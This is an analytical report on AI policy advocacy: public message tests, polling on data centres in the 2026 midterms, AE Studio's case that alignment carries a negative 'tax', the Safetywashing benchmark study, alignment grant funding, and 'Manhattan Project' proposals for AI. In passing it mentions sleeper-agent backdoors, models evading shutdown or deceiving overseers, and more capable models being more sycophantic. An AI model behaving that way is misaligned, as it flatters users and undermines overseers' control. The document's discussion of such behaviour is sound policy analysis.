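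*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the result as evidence that worries about AI generally add to one another, and that one should assume claims of distraction are false. That seems reasonable for an individual reader's opinions, since a person can take on a second worry without dropping the first. But the critics also worry about legislators, journalists and funders, whose time and money are limited. A committee with six hearing days left in the session must drop one subject to make room for another. Hoes and Gilardi did not study that kind of displacement.

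### Which frames make people want to act?

Convincing people that a danger is greater does not necessarily get them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, testing three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

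Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children did well most consistently. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to national security, had modest appeal overall and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results respondents aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of the six.

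This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how many people any of them would move to act, and even the winning message might move very few. Focus groups gave a reason for caution about the winner, because people who worried about their jobs tended to think it was up to them to retrain and seldom saw the issue as political. The researchers came from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their paper argues for mobilising the public, so they had an interest in finding a message that would do it, but no obvious interest in extinction ranking last.

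A British trial reached a similar conclusion about extinction by a different method. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms in a preregistered randomised trial. In March 2026 it reported how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on its index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores compare harms and are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes little effort. Social Change Lab's funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgets $52,750 for message experiments in Britain and the US, most of it for the lead researcher's salary.

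Extinction ranked last in both tests, which is fair evidence that it is a poor way to get the general public to act. The results were less consistent on what works best, with jobs first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so it could not have picked up the environmental concerns that American voters took to the ballot a year later.

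### The election about data centres

That issue was data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and commentators have since argued about how much data centres contributed to the result. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) contrasts an exit poll with an October NBC News survey that seemed to show the opposite. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) is by survey researchers who polled 1,000 American adults in August. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) covers a separate exit poll by Hart Research, publicised by the advocacy group Climate Power.

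The research firm SSRS ran the main exit polls for a consortium of large American media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026). NBC and CBS published very similar findings about data centres, so they probably used the same interviews and should not count as two confirmations. CBS News (2026) also gave results for a question that made voters choose a single issue.

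| What the poll asked | Result | Pollster or publisher |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue facing the country (October) | 3% said AI data centres | NBC News, reported by Reason |
| The most important issue, from a list (exit poll) | The economy first, the state of democracy second | CBS News |
| How much AI data centres counted in the vote (exit poll) | Over half said they were a crucial or major factor | NBC News, reported by Reason |
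| How much the cost of living counted in the vote (exit poll) | Nearly nine in ten said it was a crucial or major factor | SSRS for the media consortium, reported by Asianet Newsable |
| Building a data centre in the respondent's community (August) | 65% opposed | The researchers in Talking Points Memo |
| The parties' standing on AI data centres, among battleground voters (exit poll) | Democrats ahead by 21 points | Hart Research, publicised by Climate Power |

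The 3% and the "over half" are compatible because a voter may call several issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Campaigners usually quote the "major factor" question because it gives them the bigger number, but a politician deciding what to work on for a year learns more from the "most important" question. If a voter dislikes data centres but will vote based on grocery prices, a candidate can agree with her about data centres and then do nothing about them.

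Reason argues that the 3% understates the importance of data centres. Voters mainly feared that data centres would raise electricity prices, it says, so some who were angry about them may have given the cost of living as their answer. If so, data centres mattered more to the election, but the vote was less about AI.

Opinion and priority also differ on the risk of extinction. *Effective AI Outreach*, a guide for advocates, cites an older US survey in which 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In the same survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in everyday life. Many of the 22% may have thought the danger was remote, or that they could do nothing about it.

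When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and only 10% utility bills, which doesn't fit well with Reason's claim about electricity prices. Another 13% said they distrusted AI or the industry. That figure probably understates the role of AI, because people tend to give the most concrete reason they can think of. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI would help society were more open to one.

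It is uncertain whether the issue won seats for Democrats. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but the correlation cannot show which attitude came first. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. *CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the result to the economy and President Trump and does not mention AI.

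The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters decided them directly. The side that wanted restrictions won all but one or two of the 41 measures related to data centres, depending on the count. Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning.

These results were soon framed as a broader demand for AI policy. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite the NBC exit poll as a sign that voters had apparently given lawmakers "a mandate to address AI policy". The poll had asked about data centres. Voters who object to the noise of data centres have not expressed a view on whether developers should test models before releasing them, though advocates of testing will be tempted to cite them as supporters. Democratic leaders had not yet agreed on how to use the supposed mandate. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House,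 had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Should advocates open with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues think advocates should start with harms that people already recognise. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials decide it among themselves, which in the United States favours AI companies. In their view, only public pressure can change this, and concerns about jobs and children produce more of it than concerns about extinction. A law that responds to a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against a catastrophe.

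They suggest that the extinction frame is weak because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their finding that existential risk came last doesn't depend on this explanation.

Advocates who would open with extinction risk can reply that pressure is only useful if it leads to the right remedy. The data-centre campaigns mobilised people and changed local law, but they mostly won bans, moratoriums and zoning rules. A moratorium in one county may move the building to the next, and it does not require anyone to examine the AI systems inside. Honesty is another reason for advocates who believe AI could kill everyone to say so, since a legislator who signs up over electricity bills may feel misled on learning what the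 campaign was for.

Advocates of opening with extinction can add that a campaign aimed at legislators does not need a mass movement. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, opened with extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. That is an achievement, but public backing commits a parliamentarian to less than a vote on a bill would, and no comparison group heard a different pitch. The experiments did not test the extinction pitch on legislators. The American and British message tests sampled the general public, and the Schiffs sent legislators stories about competition and ethics. The evidence against opening with extinction is therefore fairly good for messages to the public and much weaker for meetings with members of parliament.

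Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the route they propose could stop at content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving the state any new ability to check what developers do. Suppose a bill to protect children from chatbots includes an age limit and a requirement for independent audits. If the industry objects to the cost of the audits, the sponsor can drop them and announce the age limit, and most of the parents who wrote to him would probably be satisfied.

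## How have researchers argued for alignment funding to a sceptical government?

An advocate who expects legislators to remove the audits from a bill can ask for research money instead. Grants oblige no company to do anything, so companies have little reason to lobby against them. The advocate still has to convince officials that the research is worth funding, and that became harder in Washington in February 2025. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice President JD Vance turned the subject from AI safety to AI opportunity, and David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", praised the change.

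AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, responded by the end of the month. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, its chief executive, Rosenblatt (2025), argued that research on getting AI systems to do what people intend also makes those systems more capable, so a government that wants to win a technological race should pay for it.

### One essay for two audiences

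AE Studio put that version on its website. Almost the same text appeared on a forum for AI safety researchers under the title *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. Most paragraphs match word for word, so the differences are easy to see.

| | Company website | Researchers' forum |
|---|---|---|
| Main analogy | The F-16 fighter aircraft | Solar and wind power |
| Example of falling costs | Precision-guided weapons | Solar panels, from $100 per watt in the 1970s to under $0.30 |
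| Model for government incentives | Defence contracts that reward good cybersecurity | Feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for solar electricity |
| Name for the politicians concerned | "us conservatives" | "right-leaning policymakers" |
| Halting AI development | Like ordering the tides to stop | The same, with a footnote saying that a global pause may eventually become plausible |
| Superintelligent systems | No caveat | A footnote saying that the methods are very unlikely to be enough |

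Anyone who speaks to two audiences changes the examples, and a defence official will probably find a fighter aircraft more interesting than a solar panel. The missing footnotes are more serious. Forum readers learned that the methods on offer would probably not align a superintelligent system, and that improving today's systems could give them new ways around human oversight. A congressional aide who read only the company's website would not have learned either. (The website version does admit that the best-known alignment technique has serious shortcomings, and both versions were public, so a curious aide could have found the rest.)

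Rosenblatt also used the administration's vocabulary. Sacks, who later accused the AI company Anthropic of exploiting fears about safety, called himself a "techno-realist", someone who believes in neither certain doom nor unlimited progress. Rosenblatt called this a sensible position for now and accepted Sacks's view that nobody could stop AI development. That meant giving up the remedy Hogarth had asked for two years earlier. It also made the rest of the essay easier for Sacks's colleagues to read, because they did not have to concede anything to an opponent at the start.

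Rosenblatt argued that alignment belonged on the opportunity side of Vance's choice between safety and opportunity, and didn't dispute the choice itself. In Entman's terms, the problem became a competitive advantage that the United States might miss, and the cause became a mistaken belief that safety slows companies down. The remedy was still alignment research, so an official could support it without accepting any claims about extinction.

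The mistaken belief is about the "alignment tax", which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. The cost can be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. If there is no tax, a company has no reason to release the unaligned version, while at the maximum tax, aligning the system makes it useless. Rosenblatt claimed that the tax is negative for some techniques, meaning that the aligned system works better.

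His example was the F-16. Reformers known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile aircraft, which military leaders thought naive because they were used to heavier and more heavily armed ones. The F-16 then outperformed its heavier rivals, and air forces around the world bought it for that reason, whatever they thought of the reformers' theories. But agility helped win air combat, which was what the buyers wanted, and pilots could test it by flying one aircraft against another. A company that buys a more accurate chatbot doesn't necessarily get one that will accept being switched off, and no simple contest would show whether it had.

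Solar power is the better analogy, partly because it undermines the claim of a negative tax. Clean electricity cost more than dirty electricity for decades, and governments paid the difference until research and mass production brought the price down. This supports spending public money on alignment while it is still expensive. The practical difficulty is that a government can measure how much electricity subsidised solar panels produce, but has no equivalent measure for alignment.

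Rosenblatt asked the government to reward companies that adopt good alignment methods, through grants, computing credits or preference in contracts, without penalising those that don't. He wanted it to pay for large numbers of AI agents to do alignment research, which he thought worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output were useful. He also wanted it to require computing centres on federal land, or with federal funding, to reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly" alignment research. Finally, he asked for public money for unorthodox approaches that other funders neglect, which is AE Studio's own line of work.

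These requests are specific enough for an official to estimate their cost, unlike the extinction statement. Only the set-aside would be binding. Because it requires the research to be friendly to capability, it would exclude a method that makes a system much safer but somewhat slower. Under the second request, someone would still have to find the useful 1%, and a wrong answer in alignment research may look convincing.

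### What the ten papers are about

Rosenblatt listed ten recent research papers as proof that the tax can be negative. By his summaries, four of them describe ways to make a model more accurate at mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. Another reduces factual errors when a model looks things up in documents, and another trains a small model to criticise the answers of larger ones. Two aim at answers that are harmless as well as helpful, and one steers a model by adjusting its internal activity. The tenth averages a model's settings from before and after alignment training, so that the model loses less of what it had learned. That paper has "alignment tax" in its title and sets out to reduce the tax, so it fits poorly in a list meant to show that there isn't one.

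In one of the mathematics papers, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones. According to Rosenblatt, this took about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, and the resulting models matched others that had needed 140 times as much. An engineer who had never heard of alignment would want to use this method. None of the ten summaries mentions a test of whether a model deceives its overseers, hides an aim or resists being shut down. The papers mostly concern ordinary product quality, and are alignment research only in a very loose sense.

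The essay's defenders can say that the distinction is less sharp. One forum reader pointed out that a technique invented for capability may later be used for alignment, or the reverse, and that methods for keeping an AI agent on its task could later help to keep it under control. That is plausible, and Rosenblatt didn't claim that every technique brings a net benefit. He wanted to refute the assumption that safety is always a net burden, and one good example would be enough to do that. Another reader objected that the argument depends on nobody building an unaligned superintelligence with current methods in the meantime.

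### Would companies pay for it anyway?

The essay's best example of a profitable technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous, and the large AI companies adopted it without needing a subsidy because customers liked the results. Rosenblatt himself says that competition requires them to use it, whether or not they care about alignment.

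The pitch is weakest for the techniques that most need public money. If a technique makes money, companies will pay for it without the government's help. The claim of a negative tax does not apply to techniques that cost money, so officials who agreed to fund alignment because it was free have no reason to keep funding it.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a technique can be worth more to the country than to the company that develops it. In an example with invented figures, three techniques each cost $2 million to develop.

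| Technique | Value to the developer | Value to others | Who would pay without the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers in customer service | $5 million | Small | The company |
| A published method for finding hidden behaviour in any model | $1 million | $10 million, much of it to rivals | Perhaps a charity |
| A safeguard that slows the model by a tenth but makes it less able to evade shutdown | A loss of $3 million a year | A lower chance of disaster | Nobody |

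The second technique is a reasonable candidate for public research funding. It benefits the country overall, but a company that paid for the research would give most of the value to its competitors. A company may also not know that a technique is profitable until somebody else has tried it. Research money would not be enough for the third technique. The government could pay to invent it, but companies would still lose $3 million a year by using it, so they would use it only if the law or a customer required it.

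AE Studio moved towards this argument in its later writing for newspapers. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) wrote that private laboratories optimise for commercial performance and leave important security problems unsolved. They wanted the government to fund that work directly, as it had funded cryptography. They also wanted large Pentagon AI contracts to require developers to spend computing power on problems such as reliable shutdown and "sleeper agents", which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model until something triggers them. This December proposal went further than Rosenblatt's position in February, when he had wanted no penalty for companies that declined to adopt alignment methods. The problems they listed were also much closer to loss of control than those in the ten papers.

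They also kept the competitive argument, writing that alignment research accelerates AI capabilities and that whoever solves alignment wins the race. This is hard to reconcile with their newer argument that laboratories lack a commercial reason to pursue it. As evidence that China understood this, they cited an $8.2 billion fund for the AI industry and official language about AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", but they did not say how much of the fund, if any, went to alignment. The op-ed ends by recalling that America built the atomic bomb, and Rosenblatt has also supported a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

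By July 2026 the claim was stronger. AE Studio's *Media & writing* lists an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal*, "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe", and summarises its message as that winning the race and making AI safe are the same problem. If that were true, a government already paying for the race would not need a separate budget for alignment. The summary also counts cordoning off dangerous knowledge as part of alignment. This refers to AE Studio's work with Anthropic on confining such knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. It may well prevent misuse, but a model that knows nothing about weapons could still pursue aims its developers never intended. Adding benefits like this one to "alignment" helps advocates win support for it, but also makes the term harder to define.

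It is uncertain whether the approach persuades officials. AE Studio reports working with senior people in Congress, the White House and the defence agencies. Rosenblatt reported that conservative lawmakers engaged with the substance when he treated them as equals, but he was describing his own meetings and had an interest in promoting the approach. The Schiffs' experiment gives no reason to expect legislators to respond better to talk of competition.

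### Measuring whether a safety gain is only a capability gain

A forum reader asked whether a government could tell alignment research from capability research that a company had relabelled to get a subsidy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a way to check part of this the year before. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general capability improvements as safety progress, and they asked how many common safety tests would let a company do this.

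They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that tests with a wide spread of scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted total on which the models differ most. This total, which they used as each model's capability score, captured about 71% of the variation among chat models, which suggests that a single factor explained much of the difference between them. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability.

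An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Five models take two capability tests, in mathematics and general knowledge, and two safety tests, one for answering truthfully and one for refusing disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | −2.0 | 35 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 48 | 72 |
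| C | 40 | 70 | 0.0 | 44 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 61 | 63 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.0 | 70 | 48 |

The average mark is 50 in maths and 60 in knowledge, and the standard deviation is about 14.1 in both. Model A is 20 marks below average in each, so its rescaled mark is −1.41 standard deviations in both. Principal component analysis gives two positively correlated tests equal weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled marks divided by √2. For model A that is (−1.41 − 1.41) / 1.41 = −2.0.

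The next step uses Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From lowest to highest, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on truthful answers. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On refusals, the models rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. The squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is −0.3.

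The company that makes model E could advertise the model as twice as truthful as model A, though the company may only have built a more capable model. It could not make a similar claim about refusals, where the most capable model ranks fourth.

Ren and colleagues found both patterns in real tests. They scored every test so that a higher mark meant a safer model, and they reported correlations as percentages.

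| Safety test | What earns a high mark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
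| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. TruthfulQA scores tracked capability about as closely as scores on one exam track scores on the other. Around half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with capability. The negative correlations matter at least as much to a government, because they mean that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Faster progress in AI would have improved some safety scores and worsened others.

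Rosenblatt and Ren's group make a similar observation, that much of what researchers call alignment rises with capability. Rosenblatt concludes that alignment is a bargain and deserves more money, while Ren's group concludes that such improvements will probably come anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain, or get worse, as models improve. Ren's argument is better for a government with a limited research budget. Public money does the most good where companies would not have spent their own, and several of the ten papers report gains in mathematics, which Ren's group counts as capability by definition.

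The study cannot settle every case, however, because it compares tests across different models, while a claim about the alignment tax concerns one technique applied to one model. A technique could improve both safety and capability in the same model, in which case the tax would be negative. The companies with the best models may also have done more safety training, which would produce a correlation between capability and safety scores even if the training caused all of the safety improvement. Ren and colleagues partly address this possibility, because they found similar but sometimes weaker correlations in base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into chatbots.

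Ren and colleagues also left out some research areas that lacked established tests, including models' inner workings and hidden "trojan" behaviours, the kind of problem Rosenblatt and Berg later called sleeper agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about the alignment research that matters most to people who worry about losing control of AI. Its figures are historical, since they describe models from 2024 or earlier, such as Meta's Llama 3. Ren and colleagues advised developers to repeat the measurements as training methods changed.

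Some researchers name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, since applicants may describe capability work as safety work to suit a funder. A fund for "capability-friendly" alignment would invite this. An official running one could ask each applicant to test the technique on a single model and report separately how it affects capability and a named danger. An applicant whose method only improved the model's performance in mathematics would then have no safety benefit to report.

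### What governments paid for

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which is reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). According to the plan, technologists often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its output), control (keeping it within limits) and robustness (making it withstand attempts to mislead it). DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead the programme with help from CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, and the National Science Foundation. The plan also recommends giving the subject priority in a forthcoming national research strategy and holding a hackathon in which academics would test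 AI systems.

The passage clearly resembles AE Studio's pitch. Five months earlier Rosenblatt had suggested DARPA-style programmes and promised systems that the country could rely on, and the plan also justifies its research by its usefulness. But the passage leaves out his incentives for companies and his set-aside of computing power. It also doesn't use the word "alignment", which the plan uses elsewhere to mean whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Other groups had asked for similar things, including the Federation of American Scientists, which had made its own proposals on interpretability and recognised familiar ideas in the plan. Nobody outside the drafting team can say whose memo, if any, led to the passage.

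The plan included a sentence that supporters of this research could quote, but it did not specify an amount of funding. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless describes the passage as a call for "major investment". In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan complained that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it to carry out the plan. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the DARPA programme and asked that it take on work that industry neglects. He was right to ask for this, given the dilemma in AE Studio's pitch.

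Only Congress can appropriate money, so a White House plan cannot. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) is the House Science Committee's charter for a hearing in January 2026, six months after the plan came out. It gives the hearing's purpose as informing future legislation. Evidence that the passage had become funding would be the DARPA programme appearing in an appropriations act or the agency's budget, followed by contracts with researchers.

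Britain put a figure on its promise from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research grants of up to £1 million each. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports a further £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calling alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives a sense of scale. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.)

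In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, and named the first 60 recipients. An average grant would be about £450,000, enough to pay a small team for a year or two. The British government shared the funding with other backers, including the Canadian and Australian governments, several charities, and companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, put Canada's share at up to $1 million. According to the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The release does not give the British government's share.

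OpenAI's contribution shows that companies will pay for some research whose results they cannot keep to themselves. Its vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no single organisation would solve the hardest problems and that independent teams should test different approaches. Her argument is close to the one for the second technique in the invented table, and a company can make it without claiming that alignment will help anyone win a race.

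British ministers also promoted the project on economic grounds. The February announcement says that progress on alignment will build trust and so speed up the adoption of AI, bringing benefits such as shorter waits for medical scans. The rules for applicants were stricter than this publicity suggested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires projects to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to, or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. A paper on better mathematics would have trouble qualifying on its own. The word "alignment" kept its meaning in this fund because the funding conditions specified it.

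| Date | Government commitment | Sum named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US Action Plan recommends a DARPA programme, research priority and a hackathon | None |
| July 2025 | UK AISI and partners launch the Alignment Project | Over £15 million, plus £5 million in computing credits |
| February 2026 | UK AISI and partners award grants to 60 projects | £27 million in total |
| February 2026 | UK government promises a second round that summer | None |

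The second round appears to have been delayed. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute still expected to reopen applications in the summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

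## How did the "Manhattan Project" comparison move from AI safety to an AI race?

Several Americans have asked their government to imitate the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It cost about $24 billion in today's money, far more than Britain's £27 million for alignment research. In May 2023 an economist proposed a Manhattan Project for AI safety. In November 2025 President Trump compared a new federal AI programme to the Manhattan Project in an executive order that had no section on AI safety. Between those dates, the people who used the comparison wanted the government to build quite different things.

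| Date | Speaker | What the speaker wanted built | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Samuel Hammond, an economist at a think tank | Secure government data centres for training and testing dangerous models | The aim |
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | Superintelligence, in a joint project of the state and the AI companies | One reason among several |
| November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress | AGI, as fast as possible | Absent |
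| Winter 2024–25 | Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio | The commission's project, with alignment research added | A condition |
| February to April 2025 | Chris Wright, the energy secretary | Data centres and the power plants to run them | Absent |
| November 2025 | President Trump | An AI platform for scientific research | Absent, apart from information security |

### What Hammond asked for

Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. His main worry was that a superintelligent machine might turn against its makers, and he thought the usual consultation between federal agencies was too slow to prevent this. A week later he gave the details in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

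The government would make the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. He hoped this would stop them racing one another. It would also build data centres with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not get onto the internet. Academics could study the inner workings of large models there, and agencies could train models for their own use without depending on a company.

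Hammond sorted AI research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work as before, which covered nearly all existing products. A model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would require confidential disclosure, safety tests and outside audits, and its developer would have to keep its weights (the numbers it learns in training) private. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

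He gave several reasons for spending public money on this. Companies had little incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that was easier to understand but worked less well. Some experiments, such as deliberately training an AI to behave badly, seemed to him too risky for a private firm. A government could also afford a training run with no commercial value, and would learn what such models can do years before companies found them worth building. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so a few billion dollars would fund a useful preview of future models. These reasons support public funding better than the argument from a negative alignment tax does.

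But Hammond's plan also required the government to build models "far more powerful" than private firms could then justify. He chose the comparison because the original project had tried to master atomic weapons, not slow them down, and he wanted to distinguish himself from people who called for a pause. He admitted that one of these models might turn out to be a superintelligence, but he preferred to find that out under controlled conditions, where the results might justify shutting down AI development. An official could adopt the data centres and the powerful models, drop the tiers and the possible shutdown, and have a programme for reaching AGI sooner.

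### From a forecast to a recommendation

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024, argues that superintelligence is only a few years away. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the U.S. government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would either merge more or less voluntarily or work under contract, as Boeing does for the Pentagon.

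Aschenbrenner thought the state would have to step in to stop China stealing the technology, to keep what he considered a weapon out of the hands of chief executives, and to win the race. He also argued from safety, because he expected competing companies to rush, whereas a country with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. In this argument, racing helps safety only if the lead is real and someone is willing to use it. Aschenbrenner imagined officials considering whether to delay a training run by three months when a report arrives that China has stolen the weights and is pulling ahead, and officials in that position seem unlikely to choose the delay.

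Aschenbrenner said his main claim, that the project was coming whether anyone liked it or not, was descriptive. But he also gave advice, writing that if the project was inevitable, an earlier start would be better. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about AI's progress and military importance believable but disputes that a state takeover follows from them. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that by presenting AI as a matter of national survival, his account helps bring about the dangerous world it describes.

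Five months later, a government body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made the project its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggests long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. Neither the recommendation nor these measures include a safety condition, whereas Hammond had wanted to compel the companies to accept oversight.

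The recommendation is also vague about what the money would buy. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In legal work, a system that only equalled a competent lawyer would meet the first half of that definition but not the second. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics soon pointed out that the nearly 800-page report offered no evidence for that claim.

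In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, Rosenblatt agreed with the commission that the matter was urgent and that America needed a Manhattan Project for AI. He asked that it prioritize both capabilities and alignment. Earlier in the op-ed, he had described a different project, devoted to alignment, that would put much more money into unconventional research. He also doubted much of the case for a race. He wrote that China had not made the computing investments that advanced AI requires, and he urged Trump not to push China into seeing AI as a contest that only one side could win.

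Asking to add alignment was sensible if the project was going ahead anyway. But Rosenblatt endorsed the project before anyone agreed to this condition, so nobody had to meet it to get his support.

### Wright's race and Trump's Genesis Mission

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said, "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project." He was there for a one-day event, co-hosted by OpenAI, in which more than 1,000 government scientists tried out AI models. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reports that he wanted more nuclear energy development at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI, and said it was critical that the United States win this race as it had won the last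 one.

By April, the "next Manhattan project" meant the AI race itself, and Wright's contribution was federal land for data centres, according to Bloomberg's *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers*. FedScoop's *Energy secretary* reports that he also thought the government should "get out of the way". Hammond and Aschenbrenner had disagreed about a great deal, but both expected the state to take charge. The label still conveys urgency, but it means little when it can describe both a government that commandeers the AI companies and one that gets out of their way.

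Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) on 24 November 2025. It describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department must build a platform that combines its supercomputers, the government's scientific data, and AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

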